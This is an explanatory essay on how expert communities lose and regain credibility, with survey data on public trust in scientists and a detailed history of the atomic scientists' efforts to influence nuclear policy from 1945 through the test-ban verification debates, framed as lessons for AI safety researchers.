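# Credibility crises of other expert communities and what AI safety can learn from them

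## What does it mean for experts to lose credibility?

A credibility crisis is a period in which people stop trusting a group of experts they used to take at their word. Three groups that advised governments on large dangers went through one: the atomic scientists who argued over the control of nuclear weapons after 1945, climate scientists after a leak of their private emails in 2009, and public health experts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Two books from around 1970, *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, have a related reputation for predicting disasters that did not happen.

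AI safety experts are a newer group with a similar job. These researchers and analysts in companies, universities, institutes and government study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Like the older groups, they ask governments to act on dangers that few people can assess for themselves, and critics often cite the two books against them. The older cases may help them see which mistakes made experts lose their standing and which remedies help them regain it, but only if it is clear what the experts lost and with whom.

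### Credibility, influence and being right

Credibility is an audience's readiness to accept claims because experts make them. Someone who reaches the same conclusion by working through the data has not relied on the experts' credibility. Influence is the effect that experts have on decisions. An expert with a lot of credibility and influence can still be wrong.

Suppose volcanologists advise the government of a small island. The islanders may believe their warnings about the north slope, but the government may still leave a village there because moving it costs too much. The volcanologists then have credibility without influence. They can also have influence without credibility, if a minister who thinks they are fools cites their report because he wants the villagers' land for a port. Credibility also differs from accuracy. After two false alarms, the volcanologists may correctly warn of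 an eruption and find that nobody leaves, or everyone may trust them when they wrongly say the slope is safe.

Talk of a "crisis of trust" in science often conflates losing trust with losing influence. David Bersoff heads research at the Edelman Trust Institute, a think tank that polls on trust. He told Pearson (2026), in *The surprising truth about trust in science*, that scientists are "not losing the trust battle. They're losing the influence battle".

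Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* that low trust is sometimes warranted. Their example is the history of unethical experiments on non-white people, which has made some populations less willing to take part in research. If a group has earned distrust, regaining trust without changing its conduct would leave its audience worse off.

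### Why governments listen to experts

The usual account of expert communities comes from international relations. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise and policy, Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share four things: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what in their field, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project that they expect to improve human welfare. Because the members are not neutral about policy, it is tempting for them to present their preferences as knowledge.

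Governments turn to such networks under uncertainty. A minister facing the loss of the ozone layer needs an explanation of how the process works and what a given action would do to it, more than raw measurements, and only specialists can supply one. Ministers do not always notice how little they understand, so they often seek help only after a crisis, sometimes one set off by the experts' own findings. In the confusion that follows, leaders may not know which policy would serve their own political interests, and the usual calculations of power are less useful to them.

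Scholars disagree about what happens next. Organisation theorists expect leaders to defer to whoever can give credible technical advice, while more sceptical political scientists expect them to defer only to advice that serves goals they already had. Haas allows for both possibilities and notes that earlier studies found scientists' effect on American policy to be slight and short-lived. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions, politics tends to decide the outcome.

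An expert community can survive some disagreement, though. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control as several factions with enough common ground to stay united against their rivals.

### Three grounds of trust

Most people cannot check an epidemiologist's model, so they judge the epidemiologist. In *‘Follow the science’*, a study of trust in scientific advisers during the pandemic, Seyd, Hamm and colleagues (2024) sort these judgements into three overlapping kinds that are standard in research on trust. People judge whether experts know their subject (competence), report it truthfully (integrity) and care about the audience's interests (goodwill, usually called benevolence). In the study's surveys in Britain and the United States, competence was central, but people also weighed how scientists behaved, how they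 related to the wider population and what part their advice played in government decisions.

People rate scientists higher on competence than on integrity or goodwill. Cologna and colleagues asked people to rate scientists on these three qualities and on openness to other people's views, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Competence averaged 4.02, integrity 3.58, goodwill 3.55 and openness 3.33. While 78% thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, only 57% thought most scientists were honest. Another 11% thought most were dishonest, and 31% chose the midpoint of the scale. This last group seem more undecided than hostile, and evidence of bad conduct could plausibly sway them.

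### Seven causes of lost credibility

The causes below recur in arguments about why experts lost standing. The examples are invented and return to the island.

| Cause | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Failed forecast | A public prediction turns out wrong | The volcanologists announce an eruption within the year, and ten quiet years follow |
| Gap between private and public statements | Experts tell each other something different from what they tell the audience | They call the crater stable on the radio and admit their doubts to each other by email |
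| Withheld evidence | Experts keep back material that others need to check their work | They refuse to show their tremor readings to a rival institute |
| Policy overreach | Experts present a judgement about values or acceptable risk as if it followed from the science | They announce that "the science requires" closing the harbour, when the readings give only the odds of an eruption |
| Conflict of interest | Experts stand to gain if the audience accepts their advice | Their institute takes money from a firm that sells evacuation insurance |
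| Open split among experts | Recognised experts contradict each other in public | One senior volcanologist urges evacuation on the evening news and another calls it hysteria |
| Party alignment | Trust in the experts depends mainly on which party a person supports | Harbour Party voters believe every alert and Farmers' Party voters believe none |

A failed forecast mainly gives people reason to doubt experts' competence. Saying one thing in private and another in public, or withholding evidence, can give them reason to doubt experts' integrity, even when the science was sound. A conflict of interest gives them reason to doubt both integrity and goodwill. The Oxford Scientist's *Public Attitudes to Science Survey 2025* found that the British public trusts scientists who work for private companies even less than those who work for government.

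Policy overreach is easy to confuse with advocacy, but it presents a policy choice as a scientific finding. Only 23% of the people whom Cologna and colleagues surveyed disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, so advocacy itself does not seem to offend many people. With overreach, a person who would accept a higher risk to keep a harbour open is told that the measurements require closing it, and she may start to doubt the measurements. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a specialist in science communication, told Pearson that people often object to the policies that stem from science and not to the science itself.

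Unlike the other kinds of credibility loss, party alignment can happen without experts doing anything. Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, found a partisan divide despite half a century of stable overall trust. Druckman told Pearson that this is partly because people changed parties. Groups with lower trust in science, particularly religious people, moved towards the Republicans, and university graduates moved towards the Democrats. A gap between parties can widen in this way without anybody changing their mind about scientists.

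### Organised opposition

Interested parties also run campaigns to discredit experts, whatever the experts have done. A hotel owners' association on the island might pay for advertisements calling the volcanologists frauds even if they had never raised a false alarm.

Organised opposition has to stay separate from the seven causes because it needs different remedies. Publishing all the tremor readings answers a complaint about withheld evidence, but it does little about the hotel owners, who never cared about the readings and may search them for something to quote. Experts who blame every loss of credibility on a campaign never correct their own faults. The opposite mistake is to blame every loss on themselves, which leads them to apologise for things that did not damage their credibility. In practice the two problems occur together, since a campaign works best when it can point to a real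 mistake.

Some evidence suggests that political leaders can shape trust in scientists regardless of how scientists behave. In most of the 68 countries they surveyed, Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between political orientation and trust in scientists. Conservatives and people on the right trusted scientists less in several European and North American countries, while people on the right trusted them more in some countries of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa. The researchers suggest that right-wing parties in some countries and left-wing parties in others have cultivated distrust among their supporters. The survey cannot prove this, but scientists' own behaviour would not easily explain why the pattern reverses between countries.

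### Who stopped believing, and how anyone can tell

Experts have several audiences, and can lose one while keeping the others.

Evidence of whether the public trusts experts comes mostly from surveys, but for legislators there are also records of the research they cite. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang compared how Democrats and Republicans cite research in documents from Congress and think tanks. KRCU Public Radio (2025) reported that in congressional committees Democrats cited science almost twice as much as Republicans did, and that in think tanks the ratio was five to one. The researchers also surveyed about 3,500 political elites and public servants. According to Digital Journal, 96% of Democratic elites trusted scientists at least partially to provide unbiased knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republican elites. Citations are weaker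 evidence of trust than answers to a direct question, because a legislator can cite a paper to justify a decision already made.

Officials show their opinion of experts by appointing them to posts and committees and by following their advice. Both signs are ambiguous, because leaders may defer only to advice that suits them. A government may follow experts because their advice is convenient, or ignore advice it fully believes because it dislikes the consequences. Whether officials follow advice is therefore a measure of experts' influence, and only indirectly of their credibility. Scientists show their opinion of other scientists through citations, honours, published criticism and willingness to sign joint statements. A group can keep the respect of other scientists long after the public has stopped trusting it.

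Surveys need the most care of these measures, although they look the firmest, because they measure different things. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks how much confidence people have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public" (Pew Research Center, 2026), which is largely a question about goodwill. The General Social Survey, a long-running American study, asks about confidence in the scientific community. Cologna and colleagues combined twelve questions on four qualities into one score. RAND's *Examining public trust in science* warns that many surveys conflate trust in scientists, in their institutions and in the scientific system.

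The choice of cut-off matters as much as the wording. In a British survey from April 2026 that Pearson describes, 84% of people had at least some trust in science, but the share with "a lot" of trust had fallen from 63% in 2020 to 34%. Because wording and cut-offs vary, figures from different series should not be joined into one trend line, and a gap between two pollsters' numbers should not be read as a fall. Even figures within a single series may not be comparable over time. The General Social Survey, for example, changed its methods in 2021 because of the pandemic.

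### How much people trust scientists now

Trust in scientists is fairly high. Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 and found a mean score of 3.62 out of 5, with no country low overall. The country rankings deserve less weight than the average, because the survey ran online, which probably brought in too many educated people in some countries, and the team's checks could not establish that a given score means the same thing everywhere. The questions were also about scientists in general, and someone who trusts them as a group may still distrust climatologists.

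*Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,111 US adults from October 2025. In it, 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, down from 87% in April 2020 but up from 73% in October 2023. The share was 90% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans.

Confidence in all eight groups that Pew asked about, including police officers, religious leaders and journalists, declined between 2020 and 2023, so it would be a mistake to blame scientists for the whole fall in confidence in them. Any estimate of how much a particular mistake reduced confidence in a particular group of experts has to account for that general decline.

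### What three cases can establish

Three historical cases cannot prove which causes matter. If each of the seven causes is either present or absent, there are 128 (2^7) possible combinations, and three cases cover at most three of them. Where several causes affected a group at once, it may be impossible to tell from the history alone which did the damage. The sample is also biased, because the cases were chosen for the experts' loss of standing. It leaves out any profession that made the same mistakes and kept everyone's trust. The wider literature has a similar weakness. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research on epistemic communities looks at single cases and at groups of scientists.

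Careful comparison can reduce the problem. The studies in Haas's volume tried to isolate experts' influence by following policymakers' beliefs in one country over time, and by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. The same approach works for credibility. If trust fell before the mistake came to light, the mistake did not start the fall. If trust fell just as far among people who never heard of the mistake, there was another cause. Experiments can vary one cause at a time, though in artificial settings.

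Cases are more useful for ruling out general claims than for establishing them. For example, one group that kept its standing after a badly wrong forecast would show that a failed forecast does not always destroy credibility.

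## How did the atomic scientists gain and lose influence over nuclear policy?

Several atomic scientists forecast the end of the American nuclear monopoly fairly well, but they lost most of their influence at about the time their forecasts came true. Between 1945 and 1963, American officials ignored the atomic scientists, sided with them on a major law, investigated their loyalty and then gave them offices in the White House. The scientists' knowledge of physics hardly changed in those years, so competence alone cannot explain why their influence rose and fell.

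### Two appeals against using the bomb

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose fame was second only to Einstein's, made the earliest attempt to influence nuclear policy. He expected a nuclear arms race once the Soviet Union had the bomb, and in the summer of 1944 he met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to urge an approach to Stalin. Roosevelt expressed interest, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) recounts in *Not just Oppenheimer*, but Churchill vetoed the idea and told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined". According to *Linkpost* (Langosco, 2022), a review of Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis's report on the scientists' failures, the two leaders then secretly agreed to put Bohr under surveillance.

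A year later seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago tried again. The laboratory had designed the plutonium reactors for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had once worked on poison gas for Germany, chaired the group. Its members included Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that secrecy could not preserve the American nuclear monopoly, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. Buying up uranium would not work, since a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. A bigger arsenal would not protect American cities from a surprise attack. That left international agreement, which depended on trust that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy. They therefore proposed demonstrating the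 bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If agreement looked unlikely, they preferred to put off even a demonstration, to delay the arms race and lengthen the American lead.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June 1945. An aide told him, falsely, that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the group had ignored the lives the bomb might save. According to the museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, but Krepon writes in *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* that Stimson and his advisers considered its reasoning and found it unpersuasive.

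On 1 June, before Franck's group had written anything, the Interim Committee, the group of officials under Stimson that handled bomb policy, had recommended an attack without warning. It then asked four senior physicists whether a demonstration could end the war. They were Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory at Los Alamos. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They admitted that scientists disagreed on the matter and, after giving their advice, disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems. The committee reaffirmed its decision on 21 June (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Von Hippel points out that the committee's question to the physicists left out Franck's main concern,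 which was what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack.

Szilard next wrote a petition, which 69 Chicago colleagues also signed. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) conceded that atomic attacks might be effective. He asked Truman not to order such attacks unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to weigh the moral responsibility of setting a precedent. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it up the chain to General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, who kept it until August. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and that neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima.

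The petition did not circulate at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, who had brought it there, later recalled Oppenheimer telling him that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure. Oppenheimer had by then advised the government to use the bomb.

The appeals failed partly because officials blocked them, but also because the decision had already been made and the experts Stimson trusted most disagreed with those writing to him. Secrecy kept Szilard and Franck from looking for allies outside the project. It is hard to know whether a fair hearing would have changed anything. Krepon thinks the arms race would have followed a demonstration too. Von Hippel notes that Stalin gave his bomb programme top priority only after Hiroshima, though a successful demonstration might have alarmed him just as much.

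### Who saw the Soviet bomb coming

Events could settle only one part of the argument, which was how long the American monopoly would last. Franck and colleagues guessed that other nations might need "three or four years" to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

Other forecasters did worse, as the historian Michael Gordin shows in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

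| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–65 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
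| Compton | May 1948 | At least 4 years, perhaps more than 20 | 1952 or later |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |

People with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb. Groves knew, as most other forecasters did not, that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He had also consulted the industrialists who built his factories, one of whom thought the Soviets would need at least ten years for a single type of plant. In 1948 Groves told magazine readers that the Soviets could not build a bomb within a decade even with the complete American blueprints, according to *When the world's at stake* in War on the Rocks.

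The physicists deserve some credit for their forecast, but less than the dates suggest. They had met Soviet colleagues before the war and rightly rated them highly. But Gordin argues that the real delays were the ones Groves had predicted, such as the uranium shortage and ruined industry, and that Stalin overcame them by force. Soviet spies also helped, and hardly any forecasts allowed for them. Many forecasters never said whether "having the bomb" meant a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. Some said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1949. Some scientists were also wrong, including Oppenheimer, who wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come".

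Being nearly right about the Soviet bomb did not help Szilard or his allies. According to von Hippel, officials reacted to the Soviet test by looking for whoever had given away the secret of the bomb. The scientists answered that the main secret was that a bomb could work at all, and that the United States had revealed this by bombing Hiroshima. Then in 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, confessed to passing the design of the Nagasaki bomb to the Soviets. The early Soviet test had been evidence that the scientists understood the subject, but officials could now read it as evidence that scientists could not be trusted. Doubts about the scientists' integrity outweighed proof of their competence, and the FBI increased its surveillance of nuclear scientists who favoured arms control agreements with the Soviet Union.

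### Winning civilian control

Only a few years earlier, the same scientists had beaten the War Department in Congress. In October 1945 Truman endorsed the May-Johnson bill, which the department had drafted to govern atomic research after the war. The bill would have let military officers hold the top posts of a new atomic commission, and it set penalties of up to $100,000 in fines or five years in prison for sharing atomic information. Representative Andrew May held one day of hearings, with witnesses close to the War Department.

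Younger scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington to object. They formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. It had a small office and one secretary. TIME's *The Atomic Age* described them as behaving "as if they were the world's guilty men". Politicians and reporters still wanted to meet them, because few had ever spoken to a nuclear physicist and the bomb was the biggest story in the country.

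Senior scientists did not back the younger group, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly. This open split among experts did not defeat the younger group, which had other allies. They included the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. May gave way and added a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified. Truman then withdrew his support for the bill, and a Senate committee spent much of the winter learning physics from scientists.

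The bill that replaced it, sponsored by Senator Brien McMahon, put five civilians in charge of an Atomic Energy Commission that would control research and the production of weapons. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves fought the bill, objecting among other things to civilian custody of the bombs. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was a victory for the scientists, though a smaller one than they had wanted. The Senate added a committee to represent the armed forces, and late amendments added harsh penalties for spreading nuclear secrets, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for full civilian control, told The Harvard Crimson that the result was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" (*Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*). The military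 still took custody of nearly all the weapons, beginning in the Eisenhower years.

### The failure of international control

The scientists most wanted an international system to stop the arms race. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, later the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, produced a plan for one. Oppenheimer played a central part in drafting it.

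*Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed that an international agency take over the dangerous activities, chiefly uranium mining and the production of bomb material, rather than relying on a promise to outlaw the bomb. Nations and private firms would keep other research and industry. The report argued that if every country ran its own power programme, inspectors would struggle to tell it from a weapons programme. Under the proposed system, a country caught with a uranium plant of any kind would plainly be breaking the rules. The plan required Americans to share what they knew, which the report considered acceptable because their monopoly would end in any case.

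Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, and he presented the revised plan in June 1946. Under his plan, the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first, which would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone had inspected a Soviet site. In December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

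The original plan would probably not have done better, though some scientists blamed Baruch's changes. Langosco quotes a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, which concluded that better policymaking would probably not have produced international control in 1945 or 1946. The scientists' method also suited the task poorly. They had beaten the May-Johnson bill by rousing American voters, who could not put the same pressure on Stalin. In *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a thesis on the scientists' movement, Drueding (2004) calls international control the goal they most wanted and least understood how to pursue.

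### "One World or None"

The movement's largest effort to educate the public was *One World or None*, a 1946 book of essays that included the forecast by Bethe and Seitz. Its title presented the choice as world unity or destruction.

This is a fairly clear case of policy overreach. Physicists could say with authority that other countries would learn to build bombs and that no good defence existed. But "one world or none" also depended on a belief about how governments behave when they can destroy each other, which is outside nuclear physics. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, no world authority controls them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945, so the two options in the title were not the only ones. Whether deterrence or luck did more to prevent their use is still disputed.

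Critics at the time asked the scientists to keep to established facts. Drueding defends them by citing the French sociologist Bruno Latour's argument that modern societies pretend to separate nature from politics while constantly producing things that belong to both. On this view, the bomb belongs to both, so nobody could have cleanly separated the physicists' facts from their politics. Franck and colleagues had offered a simpler defence themselves, saying that they had no authority on international policy but felt obliged to speak because they knew of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

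The scientists' own defence seems to me the better one, but it justifies speaking up and no more than that.

It does not make a political judgement a finding of physics. Franck's group had shown that scientists could warn of a danger and admit the limits of their expertise in the same document.

The scientists made their most sweeping claims in 1946, the year of their greatest success in Congress, so overreach does not explain the timing of their decline. Von Hippel attributes the decline to waning public interest and the scientists' return to research and teaching. Anti-communism did further damage. In 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Edward Condon, a physicist who had advised the Senate on the McMahon bill, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security", without producing any substantial allegation. Other scientists began to lose the security clearances their jobs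 required. The movement's leaders responded by telling members to label political opinions and keep them separate from scientific facts. This was sensible advice, but it did not answer people who suspected the scientists of treason. By 1950 financial and political troubles had more or less closed the movement down.

### The hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing

Scientists inside the government kept their access longer. After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon that could be a thousand times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. In October 1949 the committee advised against it. Its members doubted the existing design would work and morally objected to a weapon suited mainly to killing civilians in enormous numbers. Some hoped American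 restraint might help limit the arms race.

The committee openly presented its moral objections as moral, so this was not policy overreach in the sense used here. Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design the following year, which removed the technical objection but not the moral one.

Oppenheimer's opponents later treated the advice as a reason to doubt his loyalty. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance and presented 24 allegations. Most were about his links with Communists in the 1930s and early 1940s, and one was about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He asked for a hearing. A three-member board voted two to one against him on 27 May 1954, and the commission upheld the result by four to one on 29 June, as Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review*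 (2026) recounts.

The board's majority accepted that Oppenheimer was loyal but judged him a security risk, citing his disregard for security rules, his susceptibility to influence, his lack of candour and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission's majority dropped the hydrogen bomb from its reasons and relied on his associations and what it saw as defects of character. The formal case was therefore about his integrity, but it was brought by enemies he had made through his policy advice.

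Some of the evidence against Oppenheimer was thin. In 1949 he had told a closed session of the House committee that a former student, Bernard Peters, had been a Communist, then partly retracted this after colleagues protested. AIP's *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025) describes how the board took the retraction as a sign that others could coerce him. Oppenheimer said that kind letters from Bethe and another friend had moved him more than any threat. The hearing also covered his 1948 forecast about the Soviet bomb, which he conceded was "a bad guess". In 2022 the US Department of Energy vacated the decision, citing a flawed process.

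Many scientists protested in 1954 that the ruling lowered the value of expert advice to government. It also divided them, and many shunned Teller for testifying that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands other than Oppenheimer's. The effect on other advisers is harder to measure, because nobody can count the advice that people withheld. But they could see that high office had not protected Oppenheimer and that less famous physicists were faring worse. His brother Frank and several of his former students had already lost their jobs.

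### Sputnik and Pugwash

The scientists began to regain influence after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and Americans feared that they had fallen behind. Within weeks President Eisenhower appointed James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. He also moved an existing group of advisers into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members included Bethe and Isidor Rabi, who had both opposed the hydrogen bomb programme and defended Oppenheimer.

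Eisenhower turned to scientists because he needed people who understood missiles and wanted advice that did not come from the armed services, not because the scientists had reformed themselves or won an argument about 1954. The new advisers soon helped bring about the 1958 conference of experts on detecting nuclear tests, which began the negotiation that ended in the partial test ban of 1963.

As scientists regained influence, old complaints about them returned. In *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962), Herman Wolk, a historian at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, wrote that scientists often based their advice on political judgement, for which they had no special gift. Wolk worked for the command that flew the bombers, but his criticism was fair, and he applied it to both sides of the test-ban debate. The scientists' influence also depended on who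 was president. Lyndon Johnson overrode his science advisers on missile defence in 1967, and Richard Nixon abolished the committee in 1973.

Other scientists worked outside government. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the series of conferences it began was named after the village. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, became the conferences' first secretary general. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk there without committing their governments, much as Bohr had proposed in 1944. Pugwash working groups developed the technical basis for several arms control agreements.

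The influence of informal talks between American and Soviet scientists is difficult to separate from the other pressures on the two governments. The best evidence concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. Soviet leaders at first saw no reason to restrict a defensive weapon. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, credited the talks with helping to bring about the treaty. He had helped to organise some of them, so he was not a neutral witness, though he was in a position to know their effect.

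### Does a scientist have to be the decision-maker?

In a passage that Langosco quotes, Burja and Lerangis conclude from the failures of Bohr and Szilard that prestige, access, expertise and good reasoning are not enough, and that "to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker".

Langosco accepts only the weaker claim that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with. Ramiro, a commenter on the review, objects that Bohr and Szilard were attempting something very hard, and that officials regarded them as experts on building the bomb, not on using it. Luck also mattered. Szilard was preparing to get a memorandum to Roosevelt when he heard that the president had died, and he had no comparable route to Truman.

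Szilard's lack of office had not stopped him from influencing Roosevelt in 1939, when he wrote the letter, signed by Einstein, that encouraged the president to begin work on the bomb. The difference was that he was offering a president a weapon then, while in 1945 he was asking for one not to be used. This fits the sceptical view, mentioned earlier, that leaders defer to experts who serve goals they already have.

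Von Hippel's cases are harder to reconcile with that view, because in several of them scientists helped turn a government away from its own policy. Truman had endorsed the May-Johnson bill before he dropped it. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures from 11,000 scientists against atmospheric testing. A Senate subcommittee questioned him about Communist support in 1960, and the superpowers banned atmospheric tests in 1963. In 1986 American seismologists set up monitoring stations near the main Soviet test site while the Reagan administration was refusing to join a Soviet moratorium. Their work encouraged congressional supporters of a test ban, and Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992.

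Von Hippel concludes that scientists have changed policy when the public was interested. He took part in the 1986 project, and he selected successes much as Burja and Lerangis selected failures, so neither list shows how often scientists succeed. Each case also had other causes. For example, the 1963 ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the 1992 moratorium came after the Cold War had ended. Still, the cases refute the claim that only decision-makers can change a decision. They don't refute the narrower claim that only decision-makers can reliably change one, since none of these scientists could have counted on winning.

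The fight over missile defence is the most useful comparison because the same arguments failed to persuade President Johnson but later gained support in Congress. Johnson's science advisers told him privately that an enemy could easily defeat the proposed system and that it would provoke a Soviet build-up, but he went ahead. In 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, both senior government advisers, published the technical case in *Scientific American*. By then the Defense Department had decided to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, and residents were furious. Members of Congress who had started paying attention because of this anger now had an article explaining why the system would not work. The Senate approved the first two sites only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, and the Nixon administration decided to trade the system away in negotiations with the Soviet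 Union.

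## Why could scientists not agree on whether a nuclear test ban could be verified?

By the late 1950s the American, Soviet and British governments were asking scientists whether a country that had promised to stop testing nuclear weapons could continue in secret. This was a narrower question than whether the weapons were wise, and it seemed answerable with physics. American scientists had also just regained their access to the White House. Yet by December 1959 Soviet scientists disagreed with American scientists on almost every technical point.

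Fear of radioactive fallout had created the demand for a ban. Scientists disagreed about whether a ban on underground tests could be verified. Tests in the air or the sea were a minor problem for verification, because they release debris, sound waves or radio signals that distant stations can detect.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

When a bomb explodes deep enough to trap its debris, distant observers have only seismic waves as evidence, and earthquakes produce those too. The fastest is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth much as sound travels through air. If enough stations record when it arrives, seismologists can work out where it started. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a technical history of the negotiations, note that experts in these years relied almost entirely on P-waves to identify a source.

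To tell explosions from earthquakes, scientists relied on the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so at least some stations should first record a downward movement. The method fails when the first movement is too small to stand out from background noise.

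Small tests are therefore hard to police, because their first movement is harder to read and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. To know how many earthquakes resemble a given test, seismologists must convert its yield, the explosion's energy in kilotons (kt) of TNT, into a seismic magnitude. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so each whole step up means waves ten times as large.

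In 1958 the experts had only one underground nuclear test to base this conversion on, Rainier, a 1.7 kt American explosion in Nevada on 19 September 1957. Scientists also disputed how far away it had been detected. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no station more than 250 miles (400 km) away had detected it, then raised the figure to 3,700 km after scientists pointed to a recording from Alaska. Richards and Zavales looked at the Alaskan recording and found many blips of about the same size on the same day, so someone who did not already know when Rainier had gone off could not have picked it out.

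### What the experts agreed in 1958

The first official American assessment was optimistic. In April 1958, a panel under Bethe, with members from the President's Science Advisory Committee and the weapons agencies, concluded that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. The panel came close to policy overreach when it also judged that a ban's political advantages outweighed its risks, since it had no diplomats or political scientists. Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, raised a stronger technical objection, that the panel had not studied deliberate cheating.

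President Eisenhower wanted scientists from both blocs to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a treaty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first replied that technical experts could not solve a political problem. He agreed in May 1958, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a joint team, and the Soviet Union came with Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

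The American delegates had mixed views on a test ban. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the historian Barth describes Ernest Lawrence as an opponent of it, Robert Bacher as a moderate supporter, and the chairman, James Fisk, as neutral. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that he did not expect the delegates to need political guidance. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat.

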